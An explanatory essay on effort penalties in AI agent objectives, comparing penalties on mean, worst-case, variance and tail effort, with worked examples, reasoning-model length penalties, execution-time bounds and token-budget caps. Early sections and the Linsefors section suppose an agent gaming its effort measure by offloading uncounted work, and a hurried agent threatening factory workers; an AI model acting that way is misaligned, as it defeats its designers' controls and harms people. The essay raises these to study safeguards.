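# Effort penalties for AI agents: penalising the mean, the worst case, the variance or the tail of predicted effort

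## What an effort penalty is and what it can measure

An effort penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score according to the resources its plan will probably use, such as time, computation, energy or money. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result, for example a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages. With the penalty, a plan that finishes a task with fewer resources scores higher than one that uses more, and some tasks are no longer worth finishing.

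Nobody knows a plan's effort before the run. The same plan may take four minutes one day and an hour the next, depending on what the agent runs into. The designer therefore has to summarise the range of possible efforts as one number, such as the mean or the worst case, before penalising it, and different summaries lead the agent to choose different plans.

### Why charge for effort at all

Saving money is reason enough for most companies to penalise effort, but AI safety researchers have a further reason. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from an online collection of explanations about AI alignment, illustrates it with an agent whose job is to paint one car pink. The agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add no utility, but the agent still has reason to keep working because it is never completely certain that it has succeeded (the camera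 could be faulty, the paint could peel). It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, and more checking or a few spare cars will usually raise the chance slightly. According to the article, the agent will use up all the energy there is if for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg, a minute amount of energy.

One fix is to let the agent accept any plan whose chance of success is above a threshold, say 0.95. Economists call this satisficing. Arbital's objection is that the threshold permits a modest plan without favouring it. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, and so, probably, does a plan in which the agent rewrites itself as a maximiser.

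An effort penalty favours the modest plan. Suppose a pink car is worth 20 units of value to the agent and each unit of effort subtracts 1. Raising the chance of getting the car from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 × 20 = 0.018 units of expected value, so the agent will do it only if it takes less than 0.018 units of effort. At some point, extra certainty adds less value than the effort subtracts, and the agent stops there.

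An agent with an effort penalty is still a maximiser, and the penalty only changes what it maximises. Arbital describes the same problem for agents that must keep their side effects small. Such an agent would try to reduce its side effects to the twentieth decimal place, and would exploit any flaw in how the designer measures them. An agent penalised for effort would likewise have an incentive to exploit flaws in the effort measure, for instance by getting another system to do work that the measure doesn't count.

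### The general form

Every penalty in the comparison fits one template:

$$\text{score of a plan} = \mathbb{E}[\text{task value}] - \lambda \cdot \rho(C)$$

Here C is effort, the total resource that the plan uses, in one stated unit. It is a random quantity until the task is over. ρ is a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution of C into a single number, and λ is the weight on effort, the amount of task value that the agent will sacrifice to save one unit of penalised effort. If every available plan completes the task equally well, the first term is the same for all of them, so their ranking depends on ρ and is the same for any positive λ. The value of λ matters when the agent can abandon the task or settle for a lower chance of success.

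Designers of language-model agents already use penalties of roughly this form. *TRACER* (2026) trains a network to decide how much of each tool's output an agent should keep when it compresses its memory. It counts the tokens in a session (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), divides that count by the average of five reference runs without compression, and keeps the ratio between 0.2 and 2. The main reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus λ times this ratio. Because of the upper limit, a session that uses ten times the reference average gets the same penalty as one that uses twice the average. The design therefore already limits how much a very bad run counts, though perhaps not deliberately.

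The price itself need not be a guess. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools on a person's behalf, estimates two prices from human preferences between pairs of successful runs at the same task: a price for each unnecessary tool call and another for each unnecessary exchange with the user. The prices are separate because an extra exchange often makes the user wait or repeat something, while an extra tool call may be a useful check. RideWay counts only the excess over a reference level for each task, so a task that is long by nature carries no charge for its length. (It also departs from the template in one respect: each excess step multiplies the score by a discount factor, where the template subtracts.)

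TRACER and RideWay both compute the penalty after the run, when the effort is known. An agent that is still choosing its next action can't measure that action's effort yet. For this case, *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) applies a rough standard penalty for taking one more step, because an action's exact running time and token use may be unknown until it finishes.

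### What can count as effort

The choice of unit matters more than it seems to. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software Inspect, describes several ways of metering the same run, and they can give very different results.

Clock time is the simplest measure. It is hard to dodge because it keeps running if the agent hands its work to another machine, but it counts delays that the plan didn't cause. Inspect therefore also offers "working time", which excludes waits for a free connection, for a retry after a failed request or for a person's approval. Working time misses some background work, though, and UK AISI warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit.

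Token counts are a closer measure of computation. The designer has to decide which tokens to count, because a model typically rereads the conversation at each call, so the total can grow much faster than the text it writes. Inspect can count all tokens, only the output, or a weighted mix such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. It can also convert tokens into dollars. Steps are an even coarser measure. One turn, meaning one call to the model, often produces several messages, and a turn may be a single line or a long stretch of reasoning.

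The most physical measure of effort is energy. A commenter on *Laziness in AI*, an informal forum post that proposes heavy penalties for hard work, suggests predicting the joules each candidate goal would require and rejecting goals that need too many. As an alternative, the same commenter suggests penalising only the computation used for planning. This would favour plans the agent can find quickly, which might also be easier for people to follow.

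When an agent spends three hours waiting for a colleague's approval, the run takes far longer than usual but uses an ordinary number of tokens. The unit of effort therefore affects how uncertain effort is and how bad the bad runs are, even before the designer chooses a risk measure.

### Limits and side effects are different things

An effort penalty influences which plan an agent chooses, while a limit enforced during a run only stops the agent after it has started. When a run in Inspect reaches its limit, the software ends it early and still scores it, nearly always as incorrect. This requires no forecast of effort, but it doesn't help the agent choose a plan. An agent that doesn't know about the limit picks the same plan as it would without one and is cut off when it reaches the limit. If an agent with only a penalty picks a plan that will probably take 5 units and the run goes wrong,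 the penalty will not stop it at 60.

Some commercial products fall between the two. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for a whole multi-step job. The company's model, Claude, is meant to use the allowance to pace itself, so that it can summarise its findings as the tokens run out. Anthropic also has a setting called "effort", which developers use to control how freely Claude spends tokens on a request. This setting is different from C, the amount of a resource that a plan turns out to use.

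A penalty on side effects, which alignment researchers usually call an impact measure, penalises changes to the rest of the world. Effort and impact often go together. The commenter on *Laziness in AI* imagines an agent that values smiling faces and can either speak kindly to people or wire up their facial muscles. The wiring takes far more energy, so an energy penalty would steer the agent towards kind words. But an action can also have a large impact with little effort, or the reverse. Deleting a company's database may take one short command, while a month of proof search on an isolated computer takes a great deal of effort and changes little outside the computer.

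### Describing uncertain effort in numbers

*Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives a small example. Of a hundred runs of one plan, twenty take 2 units of effort, thirty-five take 5, twenty-five take 7, five take 8 and fifteen take 9. This list of possible efforts, with the share of runs at each, is the plan's distribution.

The mean, or expected effort, over the hundred runs is 5.65 units, though no single run takes exactly that much. The mean is useful because it predicts the total effort over many runs.

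The variance measures how widely the runs scatter around the mean. Here it is about 5.2, the average of the runs' squared distances from the mean of 5.65. Because the distances are squared, a run that takes 3 units less effort than the mean adds as much to the variance as one that takes 3 units more.

A quantile is the lowest level of effort that at most a chosen fraction t of runs exceed. With t at 40%, the quantile in this example is 7, because 20 runs in 100 exceed 7 and 45 exceed 5. With t at 10%, it is 9. In finance, this number is called value-at-risk, or VaR.

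The tail is the high-effort end of the distribution, where the rare bad runs lie. In Meggendorfer's example the tail is short, because no value exceeds 9. Real tasks can have much longer tails.

### Three plans for one task

The first worked example is a single choice among three plans. They complete the same task equally well and differ only in effort. The weight on effort, λ, is 1.

| Plan | Effort |
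|---|---|
| Steady | 10 units always |
| Mixed | 4 or 12 units, equally likely |
| Risky | 5 units with probability 0.95, 60 units with probability 0.05 |

People can reasonably rank the three options differently, depending on what they need. Someone who runs the task thousands of times and pays the total bill would rank risky first, then mixed, then steady, because the many runs at 5 more than make up for the occasional 60. Someone who will run the task once, on a machine that a colleague needs back after 15 units, would rank mixed first, then steady, then risky, because mixed always fits in the slot and may finish early, while risky could take 60. A contractor who has to name an exact finishing time in advance would put steady first and risky last.

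Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, illustrate the same disagreement with a commuter's choice of transport. Cycling to work always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 on average, but 71 on the one day in ten when traffic is heavy. The train takes at most 40 minutes on 99% of days, but its journey time has no upper limit because delays can in principle repeat forever. The car is best for minimising the average time. The train is best for someone who wants to arrive within 40 minutes at least 95% of the time, and the bicycle is best for someone who must never take more than an hour.

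The commuter can also go to the station, wait through up to three delays in a row, and then give up and go home for the bicycle. This never takes more than 58 minutes, so it stays within the hour, and it averages about 37 minutes, compared with 45 for the bicycle. The option is available only because the commuter can make a new decision partway through.

### Goals that take many steps

The standard model for decisions of this kind is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (at home, at the station, at work), the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a cost for each action. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.

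In the stochastic shortest path problem, an agent has to reach a goal state at the least accumulated cost, and where each action leads depends on chance. If the costs are units of effort, the accumulated cost is C. The classical problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected total, while *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (2021) replaces the expectation with a risk measure. Meggendorfer does too, and explains why with examples such as a Mars rover's route and a retirement savings plan. An average is much less informative about something that happens once than about something that happens many times.

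In the retry task, the second worked example, success is worth 20 units. Each attempt takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds with probability 0.1. After any failure, the agent may try again or give up and get nothing. It knows these odds from the start, so it learns nothing from a failure. After thirty failures, its prospects are the same as they were at the beginning, apart from the 30 units of effort it has already spent.

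In the retry task, a plan is a rule for when to stop. If the agent never gives up, the chance that it needs more than n attempts is 0.9 to the power n, which is about 35% for ten attempts, 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty. The chance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the task resembles the pink car example. An agent willing to make up to 66 attempts has a 0.999 chance of success, and one willing to make up to 88 has a 0.9999 chance. Without an effort penalty, the agent has no reason to stop at either number.

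## Penalising expected effort

The simplest risk measure is the mean, and a mean penalty is λ times the plan's expected effort. Many designers use this penalty without deliberately choosing it. If they subtract λC from the reward after each run, where C is the run's effort, and train the agent to earn the highest average reward, they are penalising mean effort, because the average of λC is λ times the average of C.

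### Linsefors's time penalty

Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, proposed a time penalty to stop a powerful agent from optimising too hard. Her agent maximises U(T) − λT, where U is a bounded utility function that depends on the state of the world at a single time T, measured from when the agent starts optimising. The agent chooses T as part of its policy, because the designer doesn't know in advance when further work will stop adding much and so can't rely on a simpler fixed deadline. Because U is bounded, the gains from more work must eventually become too small to justify the time.

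Linsefors claims that the agent will never run past

$$T_{\max} = \frac{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

An agent that stops immediately gets at least Umin, and one that works until T gets at most Umax − λT. If T is greater than Tmax, Umax − λT is less than Umin, so the agent would do better to stop immediately. For a pink car worth 20 units and a λ of 1, the limit is 20 units of time, and the designer can halve it by doubling λ.

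One commenter on the proposal objected that an agent in a hurry isn't safe. If it wants a widget whose parts take a few weeks to arrive through normal channels, it could get them faster by threatening the factory's workers so that they never stop to sleep. Linsefors expected the penalty to limit how far the agent exploits mistakes in its utility function, but she didn't expect it to do much about side effects that nobody had tried to specify.

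### What the bound means when duration is uncertain

The argument works if the agent knows how long its plan will take or commits to a fixed T. But a policy can also be "stop when the car is pink", and then T is random. The same argument, applied to averages, shows only that the expected value of T is at most Tmax, so a single run can last much longer. A plan that takes almost no time in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,900 units in the other has a mean of about 19, within the limit of 20.

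Markov's inequality limits how often a run can far exceed Tmax. For any quantity that is never negative, the chance that it reaches k times its mean is at most 1/k. So if a plan's mean time is at most Tmax, at most one run in ten can last ten times Tmax or longer, and at most one in a hundred can last a hundred times Tmax or longer. This bound can't be tightened without more information about the plan. For example, if Tmax is 20 units, a plan that takes no time in nine runs out of ten and 200 units in the tenth has a mean of exactly 20, and one run in ten lasts ten times Tmax.

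The guarantee is stronger if the agent can stop at any moment and lose only the time already spent. It would then abandon the 200-unit run as soon as it discovered that it was in one. Such an agent continues only while its expected remaining time is at most Tmax, so at any moment the chance that it continues for another 2Tmax is at most one half. It follows that at most 1 run in 4 lasts 4Tmax, 1 in 32 lasts 10Tmax and about 1 in 1,000 lasts 20Tmax. These limits hold only if the agent's forecasts are right, because an agent that always believes it is nearly finished can continue forever.

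### The retry task

In the retry task, one more attempt adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of expected value for 1 unit of effort. If the agent continues until it succeeds, it needs 10 more attempts on average, however often it has already failed. It therefore always compares an expected remaining effort of 10 with a value of 20, so it never gives up.

Linsefors's limit for this task is 20 units, but 12% of runs take more than 20 attempts and 0.5% take more than 50. In those runs the agent uses more effort than success is worth. Continuing is still the right choice by the agent's own standard, because it can't recover the effort already used. Its average score over many runs is 20 − 10 = 10, the highest possible under any stopping rule.

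If λ is below 2, each attempt is worth making and the agent continues until it succeeds. Above 2, no attempt is worth making and it never starts. A mean penalty on this task therefore can't make the agent give up after about twenty attempts, whatever the value of λ.

### The three plans

The steady plan's mean effort is 10 units and the mixed plan's is (4 + 12)/2 = 8. The risky plan's is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 7.75, so an agent penalised for mean effort picks the risky plan.

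The risky plan's mean of 7.75 units is only a quarter of a unit below the mixed plan's, and the rare bad run contributes 3 of the 7.75. If the chance of a bad run were 5.5% instead of 5%, the risky plan's mean would rise to just over 8 and the agent would choose the mixed plan. Telling a 5% risk from a 5.5% risk would usually take thousands of runs.

### Arguments for the mean

The expected effort of two steps is the sum of their expected efforts, even if trouble in one makes trouble in the other more likely. The designer can therefore penalise a long task all at once or step by step, and the total penalty is the same. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses this property to train language models. A common design subtracts a single length penalty after the model has finished its answer, which doesn't identify the parts that were too long. *Length Value Model* instead trains a network to predict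 the expected penalty for the tokens still to come, so the model gets a signal at each token about whether continuing is worthwhile.

Penalising the mean also never rewards padding, which is needless effort on a run that would otherwise take little. Extra effort in any run that can happen raises the mean and therefore the penalty.

Another advantage is that the agent has no reason to change its plan later, as long as its forecasts were right. If a different continuation had a lower expected effort at some point during the task, a plan that switched to it at that point would have had a lower expected effort from the start, and the agent would have chosen that plan. The mean is therefore time-consistent, unlike some risk measures.

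The strongest practical argument for penalising expected effort is that luck averages out over many tasks. The philosopher Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf an artificial agent decides. In one example, an automated rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But the system's designer is choosing for every centre that will use it. Over a hundred independent emergencies, the gamble saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and the chance that it saves fewer than the safe choice is below 0.5%. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its designers should be risk-neutral, judging each gamble by its average result.

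The same calculation applies to effort. Over a hundred independent tasks, the steady plan takes 1,000 units. The risky plan takes 775 on average and exceeds 1,000 only if ten or more runs go badly, a chance of about 2.8%. Over a thousand tasks, the chance that the risky plan takes more total effort than the steady plan is below one in a million.

The smaller the difference in means, the more tasks it takes for luck to average out. The risky plan's mean is 0.25 units per task lower than the mixed plan's, but the results of single runs differ by far more. After a hundred tasks, there is still about a 40% chance that the risky plan has taken more total effort than the mixed plan. That chance falls below 1% only after around 14,000 tasks. A company with millions of runs can therefore rely on the average, but a team with a few hundred mostly can't.

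### Arguments against the mean

However, a user who faces a large choice only once cannot rely on good and bad outcomes averaging out over many choices. In the rescue example, a risk-neutral centre would have to prefer a 34% chance of saving three people to saving one person for certain, because the expected number saved would be 1.02. Thoma finds it hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one person. She argues that an agent acting for its user should be able to reflect the user's attitude to risk. For effort, that user could be someone who runs a task once on a machine that a colleague needs back.

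A defender of the mean can reply that if an overrun keeps the colleague waiting, the sixtieth unit of effort does more harm than the fifth, so the designer should measure the harm and penalise its mean. Economists explain much ordinary caution about money in the same way, since an extra £100 matters less to someone who already has plenty. Thoma's examples are designed to rule out this reply, because each life counts equally and people still prefer the certain rescue. It is less clear whether anyone has a similar preference about tokens or electricity. People's caution about effort probably comes mostly from deadlines and budgets, which the designer can in principle write into the objective.

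Correlated overruns are a more serious problem, because they affect designers too. Thoma's calculations assume that the gambles are independent. Suppose instead that a hundred runs of the risky plan all depend on one outside service and all go badly when it fails. The mean is still 775 units, but the total is now 6,000 in 5% of cases. With independent runs, it reaches 1,270 less than once in a thousand batches. A mean penalty gives both situations the same score. Thousands of copies of one agent, with the same software and the same weaknesses, may be closer to the correlated case.

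The mean also ignores who bears the effort. If twenty people each run the risky plan once, on average nineteen wait 5 minutes and one waits an hour. The penalty would be the same if each of them waited 7.75 minutes. This may not matter to a company that pays one bill for everybody, but it matters to the person who waits an hour. (There is also a mathematical limit: for some heavy-tailed tasks the mean is infinite, and then it can't rank plans at all.)

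### Length penalties in the training of reasoning models

Mean penalties are most often used today to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. In reinforcement learning, such a model attempts many problems, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward is only for correct answers, training does little to keep the working short. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) mentions two models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens to add 2 and 3.

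Their remedy is a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The penalty per token is proportional to the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, with a small minimum. A token therefore lowers the reward ten times as much on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves a tenth of the time. On any single problem this is an ordinary mean penalty, but λ differs between problems. Since a token takes roughly the same computation on easy and hard problems, the penalty is no longer proportional to the cost of electricity and instead reflects a preference for spending computation on hard problems.

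Xiang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in this way for 100 steps. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its average output fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, and its accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On the harder AIME competition problems, its average output fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, and its accuracy went from 22% to 24%. The trained model used about 5.4 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.4 times before training.

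These savings are large, but they are averages. The tests also stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. The original model's average on AIME was close to that limit, so the limit probably cut off most of its attempts. The comparison therefore can't show how long the worst runs would have been without the limit.

Other experiments found a clearer loss of accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a version with a length penalty on the whole answer shortened the reasoning by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%. The paper attributes the loss to the penalty shortening everything, including steps that the answer needs. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that any fixed penalty must lower accuracy somewhat. A model that maximises accuracy minus λ times length stops when another token would add less than λ to its accuracy,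 which happens before accuracy reaches its maximum. The paper treats this as a defect and proposes rewarding length early in training, then penalising it once accuracy has levelled off. But in cases like the pink car example, the penalty is meant to make the agent stop before it is as certain as it could be.

Meta also trained its Muse Spark model to maximise correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time, according to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Meta gives no token counts, but reports that on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its solutions again to gain more accuracy.

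Many of these penalties aren't strictly mean penalties. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common variant in which the reward is 1 minus a small multiple of the length if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise, so length doesn't affect the reward for a wrong answer. In the retry task, this rule would give the agent 20 minus its effort for a success and 0 for giving up. The agent would quit after 20 failures, because a success on the twenty-first attempt would score −1, less than the 0 for giving up. Designers can avoid this by keeping the multiple small enough that a correct answer nearly always scores above zero.

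Some designs also penalise very long runs less than a penalty on the mean would. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, gives each successful run a token allowance and penalises the logarithm of the excess, so a run that uses 100 times the allowance is penalised only twice as much as one that uses 10 times. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a token penalty that weakens as the user requests more reasoning effort and, like TRACER's, has an upper limit.

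## Worst-case bounds and enforced caps

With a mean penalty, a few runs of the retry task take more than fifty attempts. A designer who can't accept such runs may penalise the worst case instead of the mean. But people use "worst case" for at least three things, and each leads to different behaviour.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

In the most literal sense, the worst case is the largest effort a plan allows, however unlikely. For the risky plan, this is 60 units. To find it, the designer needs to know which efforts are possible but not how probable they are.

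In work on robust decisions, "worst case" often means the largest *expected* effort over a set of plausible models. Suppose the designer doubts the 5% figure for the risky plan's chance of a bad run and thinks it is between 2% and 10%. The plan's mean effort is then between 6.1 and 10.5 units, and the penalty uses 10.5. If the mixed plan's chance of taking 12 units is between 40% and 60%, its highest mean is 8.8. This is lower than the risky plan's 10.5 and the steady plan's 10, so the agent picks the mixed plan. This is still a mean penalty, calculated with pessimistic probabilities, and it has the same all-or-nothing effect on the retry task. The agent never gives up if the chance of success per attempt is above 5% under the most pessimistic model, and never starts if it is below 5% under that model.

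The third meaning is a cap, a limit enforced while the task runs rather than a property of the plan. It limits the effort of any plan, including one the designer has badly misjudged, but it will stop some runs before they produce a result.

### Penalising the largest possible effort

The largest possible effort is 10 units for the steady plan, 12 for the mixed plan and 60 for the risky plan, so an agent with a worst-case penalty picks the steady plan. It would make the same choice if the risky plan's chance of a bad run were one in a million. The risky plan would then take 5 units in practically every run, so the agent would be using twice as much effort to avoid a bad run that will almost certainly never happen. On the other hand, the designer no longer has to distinguish a 5% risk from a 5.5% risk.

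A worst-case penalty also fails to discourage waste below the maximum. If an agent following the mixed plan spends 8 needless units on every low-effort run, its maximum is still 12 and its penalty doesn't change, so it has no reason either to waste effort or to avoid wasting it. Adding a small penalty on mean effort would solve this.

Open-ended plans are a bigger problem. Meggendorfer considers worst-case analysis often too pessimistic where chance is involved, because it takes account of events with probability zero, such as a fair coin that never lands heads. Leaving out such events doesn't help here. In the retry task, five hundred failures in a row have a chance of about 1 in 10^23, but that isn't zero, and neither is the chance of any longer series. A plan to continue until success therefore has no finite maximum. The same is true if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99, so that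 the agent needs 1.01 attempts on average, or with probability 0.01, so that it needs 100. A worst-case penalty is infinite for both and can't rank them. (Conditional value-at-risk, the average effort over the worst fraction t of runs, is a softer alternative that approaches the worst case as t shrinks to zero.)

If the penalty is infinite, doing nothing scores better. The agent is left with inaction or a plan with a stopping rule. A plan that allows at most N attempts at the retry task has a maximum effort of N and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^N, so the agent chooses N to maximise

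$$20\,(1 - 0.9^{N}) - N$$

Raising the limit by one attempt adds 1 unit to the penalty. The seventh attempt adds 2 × 0.9^6 = 1.06 units of expected value and the eighth would add 0.96, so the agent commits to a limit of 7 attempts. With that limit, it succeeds 52% of the time.

This is very cautious. The agent uses only 5.2 attempts on average, because it often succeeds early, but the penalty counts all seven. The value it obtains minus its actual effort averages 5.2 units, compared with 10 for an agent that never gives up.

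In return, the designer can use λ to choose where the agent stops, which is impossible with a mean penalty. A λ of 0.25, for example, makes it stop after twenty attempts, with an 88% chance of success. This assumes that the agent keeps to its original limit. An agent that had set a limit of seven attempts and reconsidered after the seventh failure would have the same reasons as at the start to allow itself seven more.

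### How engineers bound a program's running time

Engineers who build flight controls and engine controllers have dealt with the maximum effort of their programs for decades, because those programs must meet a deadline every time. A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a given machine. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, surveys the methods for bounding it. No method can work for every program, because such a method could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible in general. Real-time programmers therefore write only programs that are certain to stop. They give every loop a maximum number of repetitions, and either avoid functions that call themselves or limit how deep the calls can go. The agent in the retry task does much the same when it sets itself a limit of seven.

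The obvious way to find the longest time is to run the program on many inputs and record the slowest run. Most of industry did this when the survey appeared, but the result is usually too low because the tests may not include the worst input. A guarantee requires a calculation. An analysis tool maps the routes that execution can take through the program, discards routes that it can prove impossible, and works out how often each loop can repeat, sometimes with the programmer's help. It then uses a model of the processor to find an upper limit on the time for each block of instructions. Finally it looks for the route with the largest total, often by maximising

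$$\sum_i x_i\, t_i$$

where t is the time limit for a block and x is the number of times the block runs. The tool considers only combinations of x that fit the structure of the program and its loop limits.

The bound is usually higher than the true maximum, because the tool uses the worst case wherever it lacks information. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a loop with 100 repetitions, one of them slow and the other 99 twice as fast. A tool that can't distinguish the repetitions counts them all as slow, so its estimate is nearly double the true time.

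Much of the looseness in practice comes from the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. If the tool can't prove that an item will be in the cache, it must allow for the much longer time of fetching it from elsewhere. Assuming the slower case at every step can still give a bound that is too low. On one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache can make the whole program slower, because the processor then has time to fetch instructions for a branch it won't take, and these push useful ones out of the cache.

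Wilhelm and colleagues compare three published tests of such tools. In 1995, when a cache miss took 4 processor cycles, the bounds were 20–30% too high. In 2002, when a miss took about 25 cycles, they were 15% too high. In 2005, when a miss took 60 to 200 cycles, they were 30–50% too high. Processors had become harder to predict over the decade, even as the methods improved.

*On Systematic Testing for Execution-Time Analysis* (2015) notes that when the bound on a program's running time exceeds the deadline, the engineer doesn't know whether the program can really be late or the bound is merely too high. With an effort penalty, a designer who can't calculate a plan's true maximum effort has to penalise the bound instead. The agent will then favour plans that are easy to analyse, even over plans whose true maximum is lower. This may be welcome if the designer also wants plans that people can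 check.

Some engineers make the machine or the program more predictable. *Design and Analysis of SIC* (Hahn and Reineke, 2018) describes a processor core that allows precise timing analysis by removing some of the ways one instruction can affect the timing of the next. Another proposal, which Wilhelm and colleagues discuss, converts all the routes through a program into one, so the processor goes through the instructions of every branch, including those whose results it doesn't need. The program's running time then varies much less, as with the steady plan, but the program does work it would otherwise have skipped. Wilhelm and colleagues expect developers to reject most proposals that gain predictability purely by reducing performance.

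They also describe a design that keeps most of the speed. The program runs on a fast processor whose timing nobody can guarantee, and the system checks its progress at fixed points. If the program is so far behind that it might miss the deadline, the processor switches to a simple mode that is slower but predictable enough to finish on time. The commuter who waits for up to three delayed trains and then goes home for the bicycle uses the same idea. This approach works only if the fallback is certain to complete the task.

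Language-model agents seldom have a built-in upper bound on effort. An agent that writes code and reads error messages typically continues until the model marks the task as finished, and nobody can calculate a maximum number of steps from its instructions. A finite worst case usually has to come from an enforced cap.

### What makes a cap binding

In practice, many agents have no cap or exceed the one they have. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents. In the most expensive case, one user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan chose the frameworks partly because their users had reported such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects but not how common they are. The largest group of causes is retry loops, in which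 an agent keeps repeating a failing step. (That count comes from a wider set of 110 reports, which includes missing features as well as overruns, and two raters agreed only moderately on how to sort the causes.)

Several frameworks cap the number of turns or steps, and some users rely on this to limit their spending. It works only if every call to the model costs about the same. In Khan's tests, spending in frameworks with caps of this kind reached as much as 1,395% of the intended amount.

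Some tools cap spending in dollars but add up the bill only after each call returns, so they can't refuse the call that exceeds the cap, only the one after it. If an agent has 1 cent left and its next call costs 50 cents, it overspends by 49 cents. The real maximum is therefore the cap plus almost the whole cost of the largest possible call.

Khan's software calculates an upper bound on a call's cost before making it, reserves that amount, and refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small. After the call, it returns any unused amount to the budget. Khan compared it with five other tools on a retry loop with a cap of 2 cents. Each of the others exceeded the cap in all 30 of its runs, and Khan's software never did. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same cost estimate also never exceeded the cap, so the result came from checking a sound upper bound before each call rather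 than from the software's elaborate programming technique.

That upper bound is itself a worst-case estimate, and it can be just as loose. Khan's standard estimate reserves about six times the actual cost on average, and two and a half times in the median case. Asking for an exact token count lowers the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1, but delays each call by one to two seconds. With a loose estimate, an agent near the end of its budget will refuse calls that would have fitted. In one test the cap was so low that the software refused even its first call, so it stayed within the budget by doing nothing, which is also a safe choice under a worst-case penalty.

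Some models have no usable upper bound. Users can normally cap the length of a model's answer, but with reasoning models, providers also bill for hidden reasoning that this cap doesn't limit. Khan therefore excludes these models from the guarantee and recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls on reasoning.

Several agents can also exceed a shared cap even if each one checks the balance first. If they all check before any of them has paid, each finds enough money for its own call, but together they overspend. Khan reproduced this fault, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent when a lock let only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money.

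A cap that binds can change which plan is best. Suppose finishing the task is worth 20 units and a cap ends any run of the risky plan at 6 units of effort. The agent loses the 20 units in the 5% of runs that go badly, but saves 54 units of effort in each of them, so its average result rises from 12.25 units to 13.95. If finishing were worth more than 54 units, the cap would do more harm than good. The capped plan also does better under a worst-case penalty. Its expected value before effort is 19 and its maximum effort is 6, so it scores 19 − 6 = 13, while the steady plan scores 20 − 10 = 10. The steady plan wins under this penalty only when every plan has to finish. The best level for a cap depends on what finishing is worth and how heavy the tail of the effort distribution is.

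### Budgets on realised spending

Many users have one budget for a series of tasks, so it matters whether the budget limits expected or actual effort. Suppose a company allows 800 units for a hundred independent runs of the risky plan. The expected total is 775, so the plan fits a budget on expected effort. But in 38% of batches, six or more bad runs push the actual total above 800. A budget on actual effort would stop the work in those batches, perhaps with many tasks not yet started.

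Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, study this problem for a customer who pays for several language models from one budget, say $100 a month. Tasks arrive one at a time. Software called a router picks a model for each task, and the exact cost is known only when the answer arrives. If the answer is wrong, the router may try again or move on. Service ends when total spending reaches or passes the budget, and the aim is to solve as many tasks as possible before then. The call that crosses the limit still finishes and still counts, so spending can exceed the budget, as it can with tools that check after each call.

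An unexpectedly long answer therefore adds to the customer's bill and leaves them unable to pay for some later tasks. Qin and colleagues calculate the effect on later tasks in an example with two models and a budget of 7.5 units. The predictable model always costs 4 units and solves 75% of tasks. The erratic model solves every task and costs 1 unit four times out of five, but 9 units otherwise, which ends service. The erratic model is better by the usual standards, with a higher success rate and a lower average cost of 2.6 units, but the predictable model is the better first choice if between three and six tasks remain. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the expected number of tasks solved.

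| Tasks remaining | Erratic model throughout | Predictable model once, then erratic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.70 |
| 8 | 4.16 | 3.70 |

With two tasks remaining, a high-effort first call can lose only one later task, which isn't enough to justify using the predictable model, since it fails a quarter of the time. With five tasks, a high-effort first call can lose four, which is enough. With eight, the predictable model's 4 units are too much, because they would have covered several low-effort calls to the erratic model. The right amount of caution depends on how many tasks remain, even though neither model's predicted effort has changed.

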